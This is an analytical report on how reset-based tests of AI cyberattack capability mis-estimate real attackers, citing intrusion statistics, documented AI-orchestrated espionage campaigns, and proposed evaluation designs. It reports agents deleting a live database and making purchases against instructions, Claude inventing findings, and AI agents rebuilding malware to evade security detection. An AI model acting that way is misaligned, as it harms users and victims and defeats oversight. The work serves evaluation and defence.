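Real attackers can choose how much an agent remembers. They can start a new agent with no history if the old one is stuck, give the new one a few selected notes, or let the old one continue with its full history. They can't restore a live target to an earlier state, so the theory of restarts applies fully only to attacks on a copy. If defenders remove an intruder after three hours, a 15-hour run in an undefended range is a poor predictor of what happens next. The intruder must use whatever notes survived to get back into a network whose owners now know about the attack.

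## Do real attackers get repeated attempts, and do they learn from them?

Both arguments about resets depend on claims that real attackers' failures have consequences for them and that they come back with what they learned. Most of the public evidence comes from investigators whom companies called in after a break-in, and from AI companies that caught customers misusing their models.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

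*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, spent investigating intrusions around the world in 2025. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In 48% of cases, the first warning came from outside the organisation.

The median stay was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. But these workers have a legitimate login from their first day, so their long stays are weak evidence that intruders can fail and try again.

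A median of 14 days before discovery is a long time for an AI agent. If the risk of discovery were the same every hour, it would be about 0.2% per hour, and an attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would escape discovery about 97% of the time. Under the invented risk of 5% per hour used earlier, it would escape discovery 45% of the time.

The true figure for an AI agent is probably in between. The intruders in Mandiant's data were mostly people, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches. People can work slowly to stay hidden, while an agent that tries hundreds of things an hour gives defenders more to notice.

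Some intruders keep their access even after a company discovers the intrusion. Espionage groups install malware on routers and other network equipment, where standard security tools often can't run, and the malware routinely survives reboots and ordinary clean-up. One such program went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover an intrusion that old, they can't tell how the intruder got in or how many attempts it took.

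Intruders also pass access on to each other, and criminals have made a business of it. Among the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, 10% began with access that someone else had already gained. For ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, the share was 30%, double the previous year's. The median time between the first break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. In a test, RAND's researchers saw one AI model benefit from another's progress in a similar way.

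### Ways in that attackers can rehearse

Attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, which accounted for 32% of intrusions. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks an employee into giving access over the phone, accounted for 11%, and email phishing for 6%. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) notes that the voice phishing figure covers only the cases where Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in.

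In the roughly one-third of intrusions that began with a software flaw, attackers who could get a copy of the software could practice on it, so a test with free retries may be a fair model of how they prepared. Attackers who call a company's employees can't practice on a copy first. If one call fails, they can try another employee, but the first may report the call.

### Failures that nobody recorded

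Mandiant measures time from when an intruder gets in, so its figures exclude an attacker who tried forty passwords and gave up. Companies that remove an intruder within an hour also have less reason to hire Mandiant.

Suppose that out of 1,000 campaigns, 900 never get in, defenders end 60 within an hour, and 40 last for weeks. If Mandiant sees only the last 40, the median duration will be several weeks, even though most campaigns never got in. Leaving out the failed and short campaigns makes attackers look more persistent than they are. But intruders nobody has found yet are also missing, and including them would raise the median.

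The median also depends on the mix of cases. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers, so other intruders may be no harder to find than before.

Records of attacks that used AI have similar gaps. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026, 177 of them in 2026. Its compilers warn that it includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers.

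In 197 of the 289 attacks, the AI only assisted a human. Wiping the AI's memory makes little difference in these cases, because the human still remembers what went wrong.

### Reconnaissance and persistence in an attack

What an attacker keeps after a failure depends on how far the attack had got. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use a standard division of attacks into seven stages:

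1. Reconnaissance
2. Weaponization, or preparing the malicious tool
3. Delivery
4. Exploitation
5. Installation, where the attacker secures lasting access
6. Command and control, or communicating with the compromised machine
7. Actions on objectives, such as stealing data

Researchers at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had collected. People had used AI at every stage of an attack. For reconnaissance, they asked about published software flaws and about the staff and systems of organisations that interested them.

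Much of this research never touches the target, so an attacker keeps it after a failed delivery, but an agent whose memory is wiped loses it. Attackers mostly establish persistence at the fifth stage. One who is stopped earlier has to get in again, while one who has passed that stage may still have a foothold after a later step fails. Real attacks therefore fall between the two extremes of the earlier five-stage example, where the agent kept either all of its progress or none.

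Rodriguez and colleagues also found that tests of AI had covered too little of evasion and persistence, the skills that determine how many attempts an intruder gets.

But we can't tell from their data how often attackers succeed. The researchers give no success rate for the 12,000 attempts. An "attempt" can be a request for help with a script, and one intrusion could involve dozens of them or none. The data also date from early 2025 or before, when models could do much less on their own.

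### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an AI agent that carried its memory forward. In September 2025, the company discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers breached about one target in six.

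Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The attackers' software kept track of each attack across sessions. Claude also wrote files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected, the techniques it had used and its progress. With these records, the group could resume an attack after an interruption, hand it to another operator or continue it over several days. Claude kept a separate record for each target, so the records mainly preserved knowledge of particular victims rather than general experience.

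This directly supports the argument that a memory wipe removes something real attackers have. It is weaker evidence that they learn from failure. Attackers who resume an interrupted attack keep their progress, but Anthropic describes no case in which notes from a failed intrusion helped a second one succeed.

The notes were also unreliable at times because Claude sometimes made up findings, so people spent part of their effort checking its claims. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written soon afterwards, judged that models still had trouble remembering a network's layout and recovering from dead ends. A record outside the model would help it remember the layout, and human supervision would help with both problems. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy suggest that newer models need less of this help.

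Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the next ten days as it found them. An attacker who relies on a commercial model therefore faces both the victim's defenders and the AI company's. In a capability test, nobody bans the agent's account for carrying out an attack.

### Detection as feedback

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they aren't typical of misuse.

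One case clearly involves learning from failure. A Russian espionage group, whose targets included more than 20 government, defence and research organisations, used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product flagged a program, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it, and the group then used the new version.

Detection normally makes an attacker's later attempts harder, because a security company that recognises a tool at one victim can block it at all its other customers. In this case, the attackers also learned from detection what to change, and the AI did much of the work of replacing the tool. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't report how often the rebuilt tools got into a network that had blocked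 the earlier ones.

A second group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted around fifty organisations. It saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions between sessions. It also had agents search for unknown flaws in security products, test exploits on laboratory copies of those products, and revise the exploits until they worked. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, so this way of working no longer requires an experienced team. Anthropic adds that free software now provides much of the structure used in the 2025 espionage campaign.

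Some attackers now automate the whole attack. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* covers an assessment in which Google described agents that troubleshoot their own failures, but had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack. Google had seen one by November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that studies software updates to work out which flaws they fix, then writes and uses an exploit, with no person involved at any stage. Stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

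The system was fast but left a lot of traces. The attackers also had a script that removed other intruders' back doors, so they evidently expected some targets to be compromised already. A test that always starts from a clean environment leaves out rival intruders and whatever they have broken or left open.

Otto also mentions two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that were fixed in October 2026. Within days of the fix, hundreds of supposed exploits for them had appeared. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. People were evidently willing to produce many exploits that failed.

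### Any victim or one victim

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the break-ins to weak passwords on devices exposed to the internet. The attacker had limited skill but used commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write tools.

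This case is unusual because the attacker's failures are on record. The attacker left notes on a publicly accessible server, and the notes list many attempts that failed because the target had repaired the flaw, had closed the connection or was running a version that the exploit didn't work on. When a target was hard, the attacker moved to an easier one.

All the obstacles AWS lists were there before the attacker arrived. The failures didn't come from locked accounts or from defenders responding to an earlier attempt, so a test with resets could have reproduced them. For this attacker, retries without consequences seem fairly realistic as long as each one is against a new victim.

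The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes a similar case in which the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent looking for its cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

An attacker who will accept any target is much more likely to succeed than an equally skilled attacker who needs a particular one. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 companies, an attacker who will accept any of them has a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^30) and would break into three on average, while an attacker who needs one particular company has a 10% chance.

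A Russian-speaking criminal group described in Anthropic's 2026 report found a method that worked against one AI company and used it, with small changes, against about thirty in four days. The group most wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Anthropic is describing the defence of its own product, so outside confirmation would be useful. Still, the case suggests that an attacker can have many attempts, a store of stolen credentials and a method that has worked elsewhere, yet fail to reach one well-protected target.

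An attacker who will accept any victim loses little when an attempt fails. What the attacker learns about that victim's network is of little use against the next one, which will be different. Lessons about widely used software are more useful because they apply to many victims.

For an attacker who needs one particular victim, a failure does more harm because it can give the whole campaign away, but anything it teaches is more useful because it is about the one system they need to enter. The long stays in Mandiant's espionage cases suggest that such attackers try hard not to be noticed.

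Some attackers prepare for the victim to reset its systems. A French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political organisations in spring 2026 tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring systems from them would also restore the infection.

### From reported breaches to success rates

These cases show that some real attackers get many attempts and carry knowledge from one session to the next, but they don't measure how much either changes an agent's chance of success.

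The measured success rate of attacks depends on who is counting. The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that, of the first five attacks with AI agents that Switzerland confirmed, four succeeded. That 80% is not a reliable success rate for attacks on Swiss organisations, because failed attacks are less likely to come to the authorities' attention. Anthropic's counts are more useful because it could see its customers' failed attacks as well as their successful ones.

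Even a complete count of targets wouldn't give the success rate per attempt. If the activist made one attempt at each of the 42 targets, each attempt had about a 33% chance of success. With ten independent attempts per target, a 4% chance per attempt would produce the same 14 breaches, and with thirty attempts, 1.3% would. The same count could therefore describe an attacker who hardly needs retries or one who depends on them almost completely.

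The effect of memory is even harder to isolate, because attackers who keep good records tend to have other advantages. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out more for how well they coordinated models and tools than for their technical skill. If attackers who carried memory over from earlier attempts succeeded more often, their better tools or larger teams could be the reason. Separating these effects would require knowing how the same attackers would have done against the same targets without their notes, and no public record of an intrusion includes that.

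## When does a reset score come out too high, and when too low?

An attacker can learn from a failed attack on a real company, but the attempt can also alert the defenders. The earlier detection model included only the effect on defenders. It can also account for the attacker's learning if the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next.

### Detection and learning together

Suppose an agent's first attempt succeeds with probability 10%. Each failure it remembers raises its chance by 10 percentage points, so the second attempt succeeds with probability 20%, the third with 30%, and so on. As before, each failure ends the campaign with probability d, and the attacker plans up to ten attempts. If pⱼ is the chance of success on attempt j, the chance that the campaign succeeds is

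P = p₁ + (1 − p₁)(1 − d)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − d)²p₃ + …

With d = 0.1, the first few steps are:

- The first attempt contributes 0.1.
- The attacker reaches the second attempt with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the first must fail and the failure must not end the campaign. This attempt contributes 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162.
- The attacker reaches the third attempt with probability 0.81 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.583, which contributes 0.583 × 0.3 = 0.175.
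- The attacker reaches the fourth with probability 0.583 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.367, which contributes 0.367 × 0.4 = 0.147.

These four attempts add up to 58%, and all ten add up to 77%. If one failure in five ends the campaign instead of one in ten, the ten-attempt total falls to 59%.

In a standard test of the same agent, every attempt has a 10% chance of success, so pass@10 is 65%. That score is 12 points too low if the chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) is 0.1, and 6 points too high if d is 0.2. It matches the agent's success rate in the campaign when d is about 0.16, or roughly one failure in six.

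### If the agent learns more slowly

The assumed 10-point gain is generous. The experiments on memory, mostly outside security, found gains of about 5 to 10 points from one remembered failure, and none showed that the gain repeats after every failure. If a 10-point gain did repeat, this agent's tenth attempt would be certain to succeed. The table shows the chance of success within ten attempts for agents that also start at 10% but learn more slowly.

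| Gain after each failure | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | Value of d at which pass@10 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 46% | 34% | 0 |
| 2 points | 88% | 61% | 44% | 0.08 |
| 5 points | 98% | 71% | 52% | 0.13 |
| 10 points | 100% | 77% | 59% | 0.16 |

With a gain of 2 points, pass@10 is already slightly too high at d = 0.1. At the same d, it is also barely too high if the agent's chance of success rises from 10% to 20% after its first failure and then stays there. The campaign then succeeds 64.8% of the time, compared with a pass@10 of 65.1%.

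The number of attempts matters even more than the speed of learning. With the original 10-point gain, pass@2 is too low unless more than half of all failures end the campaign. For pass@10 the threshold is 16%, and for pass@30 it is 1.6%. A score that allows 30 attempts is therefore much more likely to be too high than one that allows two.

### The same runs, two different errors

The agent's average success rate is 10%, far below both 77% and 59%. In this model the average can never be too high, because the first attempt alone succeeds 10% of the time and later attempts can only add to that. At d = 0.2, pass@10 overstates the attacker's chance by 6 points, while the average from the same runs understates it by 49. People may keep disagreeing about whether resets overstate or understate what agents can do if they don't specify which score they mean.

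Published scores follow different rules. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, and the appendix to its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists how each is scored. AISI's CTFs use the average success rate. Anthropic's collection of 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, uses pass@8. OpenAI uses pass@12 for its CTFs and pass@16 for its 15 internal cyber ranges. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task would score 10%, 57%, 72% and 81% under these four rules.

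The index can still measure progress despite this, provided each benchmark scores all models in the same way, but not all of the scores can be read as an attacker's chance of success. The choice of k also fits some of the targets badly. Eight attempts with no penalty for failure are realistic for a smart contract, because an attacker can copy it from a public blockchain and test the attack in a simulation. Sixteen such attempts at a company network usually aren't realistic, yet this is the most generous rule of the four, and it applies to a kind of target where failures are likely to matter most.

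### Live targets often allow several attempts

Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt at a stateful target, so d = 1 in the model and the agent above has a 10% chance of success however fast it learns. This rule is stricter than their explanation for it, in which statefulness makes repeated attempts less feasible but doesn't rule them out.

Even on a target so dangerous that half of all failures end the campaign, an agent whose chance of success rises by 10 percentage points after each failure succeeds 28% of the time, nearly three times as often as with a single attempt. An agent that doesn't learn succeeds 18% of the time.

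The login page that Wei and colleagues give as an example is even more forgiving at first. If it locks an account at the fifth wrong password, the agent gets five guesses. Its chance of getting in is then 41% if it learns nothing from its failures, and 85% if each failure raises the next guess's chance of success by 10 points. Many systems also set the count back to zero after a while, so an attacker who knows the rule can stop after four guesses and wait, or try the same few passwords on other accounts.

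The one-attempt assumption also affects which of an attacker's improvements an audit counts. For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues count only gains in the first attempt's success rate. This excludes rewriting the instructions after each failure, the most effective method in their experiments, even though an attacker with five attempts could do so four times. The exclusion is odd because the paper mainly argues that audits underestimate what attackers can do.

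One attempt is still a reasonable approximation for some attacks. A failure may alert defenders to the only way in, or a spy agency may stop after being noticed once. But a tester would need a reason to think that one failure would end the attack, and the fact that the target keeps a record of failures isn't enough.

### Rehearsal on a copy

Wei and colleagues do allow the attacker to practise beforehand, and this can matter more than the number of live attempts. GPT-6 Astra also practised first in one of Irregular's tests. It had found a flaw in a mobile phone that let an app change or delete text messages without permission. Before touching the message it was supposed to alter, it confirmed that the exploit worked on databases it had created itself, where a failure would have had no consequences.

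States seem to rehearse on a much larger scale. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* describes files about Expedition Cloud, a training platform that a Chinese company built for practising attacks on replicas of real foreign networks. The files mention power, energy transmission and transport. A reconnaissance group first maps the replica, and an attack group then uses the map to plan and carry out the operation. The platform records every action, so analysts can replay a run and compare it with others. Reusable templates let the teams start the same scenario again. The platform therefore combines an environment reset with memory carried over from earlier runs, a combination that standard AI tests leave out.

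Outside experts were highly confident that the files are genuine. The files don't identify the customer or any particular operation, so they show that somebody prepared to rehearse attacks, but not that a rehearsal led to a successful attack.

Both the average success rate and pass@10 can be too low when an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target. Suppose a break-in needs a working exploit, which the agent produces one time in ten, and then a route through the network, which it finds half the time. In a test that starts from nothing, the average success rate is 5% and pass@10 is 40%. An attacker who keeps working on a copy until the exploit is ready has a 50% chance on the first live attempt. Even pass@10 would be too low for this attacker, who might have only one chance at the real target.

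The advantage shrinks if the copy is poor. If an exploit that works on the copy fails on the real network one time in five, the 50% falls to 40%, the same as pass@10. Making a good copy can also be risky. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told The Record that attackers could get into the real network, map it, practise on a replica and come back later. The defenders may notice the first visit, or change the network before the second.

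Cary also said that practice "reduces your time on target". If defenders have a 5% chance of catching an intruder each hour, cutting a ten-hour operation to two hours raises the chance of finishing unnoticed from 60% to 90%. Rehearsal can therefore reduce the risk of detection as well as improve the agent's success rate. But it won't necessarily show how defenders will react. The exercises in the leaked files include no role for defenders, and neither do most of the ranges used to test AI.

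### Five situations

Whether a reset score is too high or too low depends mainly on the consequences of a failed attempt and on whether its lessons apply to the next one. The table applies when the test target is about as hard as the real one and the attacker can make at least k attempts. In the second situation, success means breaking into at least one victim's system.

| Situation | Average success rate | pass@k |
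|---|---|---|
| A program the attacker can copy and attack offline | Too low | Too low if the agent learns, otherwise about right |
| Many interchangeable targets | Too low | About right |
| One closely monitored target | Could be either | Probably too high, especially for large k |
| One poorly monitored target | Too low | Probably too low if the agent learns |
| A task the agent solves on nearly every first run | About right | About right |

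**When the attacker can copy the program**, d = 0, so anything useful the attacker learns from earlier attempts makes pass@k too low. The attacker can also keep trying after the tenth attempt. But as with Anthropic's Firefox test, the finished exploit may not be enough against a real victim. In one of Irregular's challenges, Astra exploited a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's content sandbox was switched off. A complete attack would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

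An attacker who will accept any of many similar victims gets a fresh target after each failure, much as an agent in a test gets a reset environment. If an agent succeeds in 1.7% of attempts, as in Irregular's encryption challenge, it has an 82% chance of at least one success against 100 similar targets. Irregular argues that testers should treat such a challenge as practically solved when each attempt costs so little.

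This works even for an attacker who learns little. The attacker behind the 600 break-ins that AWS investigated couldn't debug failed exploits and struggled when conditions differed from the AI's plan. Notes on one victim described its main systems as well protected, with no way in, but there were plenty of easier targets.

Pass@k only roughly estimates an agent's chance of success across many targets, because targets are not all equally hard. If 90% of companies are impossible for the agent and the other 10% are easy, attacking ten different companies gives a 65% chance of at least one success, but attacking one company ten times gives only 10%. A test that repeats one task can't distinguish these cases. Its results apply to many victims only if their weaknesses resemble the one in the test.

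A reset score is likely to be too high when the agent has one closely monitored target, because a failed attempt would hurt its chances more than the lessons would help. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario. On a network modelled on military intelligence work, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when there was one.

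The model with d can't explain that last result, because a penalty for failing wouldn't affect an agent that never fails. The defenders must have lowered the chance of success within an attempt. This means the average success rate can be too high in practice, although it was always too low in the model. Suppose defenders cut the agent's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 5%, half of all failures end the campaign, and the agent learns nothing. Its chance of ever succeeding is then 9.5%, slightly below the 10% average from an undefended test.

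The range from 0% to 55% shows that "monitored" can cover very different levels of protection. One company's defenders may stop every attack while another's let half of them through. The experiments had only a few scenarios, and the defenders had full access to the machines they protected, so these figures don't give a typical value for a real company.

A reset score can come out too low when the agent attacks a single, poorly monitored target, because defenders who rarely react let it keep learning from its failures. The table for slower learners gives a rough threshold. If an agent starts at a 10% success rate and gains 2 percentage points from each failure, pass@10 is too low as long as fewer than 8% of failures end the campaign. In AISI's exercise on its own research platform, a basic alerting system flagged nothing the agent did, which suggests that some organisations are below that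 level. A company that looks well defended can also be poorly monitored if nobody reads its alerts.

Retries and memory make little difference on a task the agent already solves on nearly every first run. With a success rate of 98% and d = 0.2, the chance of success is between 98% and 100% whether or not the agent learns. Both Astra models are close to this level on Zero Energy, which AISI reports they solved in every completed run.

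The models' scores may still overstate how well they would do against a real company, for reasons unrelated to resets. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI left out human defenders. It also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulated network. The models also only had to recover one administrator's password hash, a narrower goal than stealing data or staying hidden for months.

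### Payments and deleted records

An intruder needs to succeed only once, but a company that uses an agent to pay invoices needs it to succeed every time, because a later success doesn't recover money sent to the wrong account.

The difference can be large for the same agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 and operates a computer through its screen. The agent succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks (its pass@10), but it succeeded on all ten runs for only about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Someone who can discard failed runs could therefore use the agent for most of the tasks, while someone who has to live with the failures could rely on it for only about a third.

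An agent with a high average success rate can still lose an unacceptable amount of money. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 payments with a success rate of 99%. Each correct payment saves $5 of staff time and each wrong one loses $1,000, so the agent saves $4,950 but loses $10,000. To break even, it could get at most about one payment in 200 wrong. If a test allowed two independent attempts at each payment and counted the better one, the same agent would score 99.99%. Retrying can even cause the loss. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again pays twice.

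*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of actions like these. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server, erasing months of work.

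A formatting mistake and a deleted database lower an agent's success rate by the same amount. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring separately how often an agent breaks rules and how bad the results are when it does. They keep these measures out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophes that an agent causes 1% of the time.

An agent that remembers deleting the wrong records may avoid doing it again, so a test that wipes its memory could understate how well it handles later tasks. But the first set of records is gone unless the company has a backup. Even a recent backup is only a partial environment reset, because it doesn't restore work done since the last copy. A payment has no similar reset if the recipient refuses to return it. For an agent doing this kind of work, pass@k is nearly always too favourable, and even the average success rate can make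 the agent look safer than it is.

### Can the two errors cancel?

Free retries can make up for lost memory, and in the original example they do when d is about 0.16. A tester might hope that something similar happens in general, so that pass@k comes out about right.

A standard test measures neither how much an agent would learn, because it wipes the memory, nor how often a failure would end a campaign, because it restores the target. How much an agent learns depends on the model, its notes and how informative the failure is, whereas d, the chance that a failure ends the campaign, depends largely on the defenders. There is therefore no reason to expect a company to detect exactly enough failures to offset the agent's learning.

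The errors can also cancel out on average and still be large for each target. Suppose the agent from the original example attacks one company where 5% of failures end the campaign and another where 30% do. Its chances of success are 88% and 46%, which average 67%. This is close to the pass@10 of 65%, but that score is about 20 points too low for the first company and about 20 points too high for the second. The first company would underestimate its danger, and the second might spend money it didn't need to.

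Learning and detection may also be connected, because a noisy experiment can both reveal a lot about a network and set off an alarm. An agent that learns quickly may therefore get caught quickly. Another agent may learn from its failures how to avoid the alarms, in which case d falls as its success rate rises. The Russian espionage group was trying to do this when it used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

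Even if pass@10 matches the real chance of success for one model, it may not for that model's successor. On a target where d = 0.16, an agent that starts at 10% and gains 10 points from each failure has a pass@10 of 65% and a real chance of about 65%. If its successor starts at 50% on the same target and learns at the same speed, pass@10 rises to over 99% but the real chance rises only to 89%, so pass@10 is now too high by 11 points.

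## How could a test measure both effects?

A tester could measure learning and the consequences of failure separately by letting an agent fail once and then having it retry under different conditions. Suppose an agent attacks a defended network and fails. Before restoring anything, the tester saves the network as the agent left it, the defenders' alerts and notes, and the agent's own transcript and files. The tester can then run four retries, starting from either a copy of the damaged network or a restored one, with or without the agent's memory. In a fifth retry, on the restored network, the tester tells the agent only that an earlier attempt failed.

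The tester has to decide what counts as the agent's memory and what counts as part of the environment. The agent's scripts and tools belong with its memory, since real attackers keep theirs, so the tester should save or delete them along with it. The defenders' knowledge is part of the environment, so a reset is incomplete if an AI defender keeps its notes on the last attack.

### What each comparison isolates

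- *Memory or no memory, on the restored network.* The difference is what remembering a failure is worth when the failure has no consequences.
- *Damaged or restored network, without memory.* The difference is the net effect of what the first attempt left behind. Locked accounts could make it negative, and a surviving foothold could make it positive. Repeating the comparison with the defenders switched off would help to separate the two.
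- *Memory or no memory, on the damaged network.* The difference shows whether notes still help after the defenders have reacted, for example by changing the passwords in them.
- *Memory on the damaged network or a plain retry on the restored one.* The difference is the gap between a persistent attacker and a standard test.

The plain retry shows how often the agent succeeds by luck, and the notice shows whether merely hearing about a failure changes the result. The notice had no significant effect in Ye and colleagues' software repair experiment, but it might have one in attacks on a network.

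Every condition should have the same total computing budget, including the tokens for writing and reading notes. If each retry gets 30 million tokens and the notes use 5 million, the agent has 25 million left for the attack. Without this rule, an agent with memory might do better only because it processed more text. In a longer campaign, an agent without notes may be able to make an extra attempt, so the tester should report how many attempts each agent made.

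### An example with invented results

Suppose an agent makes 500 first attempts and succeeds in 200 of them, or 40%. The tester retries each of the 300 failures once under every condition, with these results:

| Network | What the agent receives | Retries that succeed | Retries in which defenders remove the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | Nothing (plain retry) | 20% | 40% |
| Restored | Notice of failure only | 22% | 40% |
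| Restored | Full record | 30% | 30% |
| Damaged | Nothing | 10% | 65% |
| Damaged | Full record | 18% | 50% |

With the full record and a restored network, the agent succeeds in 30% of retries. Learning explains only part of this, because plain retries succeed 20% of the time. The notice accounts for another two percentage points, and the remaining eight depend on what the record contained.

Comparing retries with first attempts would mislead in the other direction, because the retries include only tasks the agent has already failed, which are harder on average. The success rate falls from 40% to 30%, which could be mistaken for evidence that memory made the agent worse.

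Damage from the first attempt lowers the agent's success rate by 10 percentage points without memory and 12 with it. An agent with the full record therefore succeeds 18% of the time on the damaged network, close to the 20% for a plain retry. A tester who ran only those two conditions might conclude that resets hardly matter, even though learning and the consequences of failure each changed the result by about 10 points.

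Memory may help on the damaged network because the agent has learned to avoid whatever got it caught. The last column shows that defenders remove the agent less often when it has the record.

### Success by attempt number

For campaigns of more than two attempts, testers should report the success rate on the first attempt and the share of campaigns that have succeeded by the end of each later attempt. They should also state the maximum number of attempts and the budget for each attempt.

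*AgentRedBench* (2026) reports its results this way. An AI attacker tries to trick agents connected to business software and can revise its approach after each failure. It had up to five attempts at each of 215 scenarios against eight models, and 1,017 attacks succeeded. Of these, 64.8% succeeded on the first attempt and 82.0% within two. The average number of attempts needed for a success ranged from 1.07 against Gemini-3 Flash to 2.41 against GPT-5.4, so a test with only one attempt would have missed a much larger share of the successful attacks on GPT-5.4 than on Gemini-3 Flash.

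Assuming every model faced every scenario, the attacker succeeded in about 38% of first attempts but only 16% of second attempts. The easiest cases were already gone by the second attempt, so the drop doesn't show that the attacker learned nothing. In a small pilot, the attacker substantially changed its approach in 60% of the 15 scenarios that reached a second or third attempt. Comparing these results with plain retries of the same cases would show whether the changes helped.

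The usual pass@k estimator doesn't work for campaigns in which the agent learns from earlier attempts, because it ignores the order of attempts. Suppose an agent fails eight times, works out the answer and succeeds on its ninth and tenth attempts. With 2 successes in 10 runs, the estimator gives a pass@2 of 38%. But if the agent always needs eight failures to find the answer, its real chance of success within two attempts is zero.

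The tester has to run many whole campaigns and count how many have succeeded by each attempt, so a campaign of ten attempts is a single observation. Campaigns that defenders end early must stay in the total. Suppose 10 of 100 campaigns succeed on the first attempt, defenders then end 40, and 10 of the remaining 50 succeed on the second attempt. The success rate within two attempts is 20%, but leaving out those 40 campaigns would raise the rate to 33%.

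### Detections and damage

*Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study of AI attackers facing an AI defender on two simulated networks, records the time from the attacker's first observable action to its first detection, and what revealed the attacker. A test should also report how long the defenders then took to stop the attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a defender on the military network noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. On the company network, the same model noticed the attacker after about two hours and never contained it.

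*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Ho, 2026) scores damage separately from technical findings. Penetration testers attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. In Ho's student pilot study, four models each had 30 minutes on a simulated business website and 30 on a simulated water-treatment plant. An automatic check tested every 20 seconds whether the service still worked, and a separate risk-management score fell when an agent exposed sensitive data or made unsafe changes to the plant.

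Claude Haiku found 8 of the plant's 10 known weaknesses, more than any other model, but the plant passed only 17% of the checks during that model's run. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini kept the website running and found 8 of its 11 weaknesses, but exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. A score based only on findings would hide both problems. Each model ran only once on each target, in new containers, so the pilot can't show whether these problems were typical of the models or happened by chance.

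Defenders can do damage too. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defenders that stopped every attack on the 30-machine network did so by blocking connections until every server was unreachable. A real company would have had to stop work. Checks like Ho's would show whether a defence blocks legitimate users as well as the intruder.

### Published results from defended ranges

AISI and RAND have both called for tests with active defenders. In April 2026, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time response. Zero Energy, a range AISI reported on in December, still had no security team.

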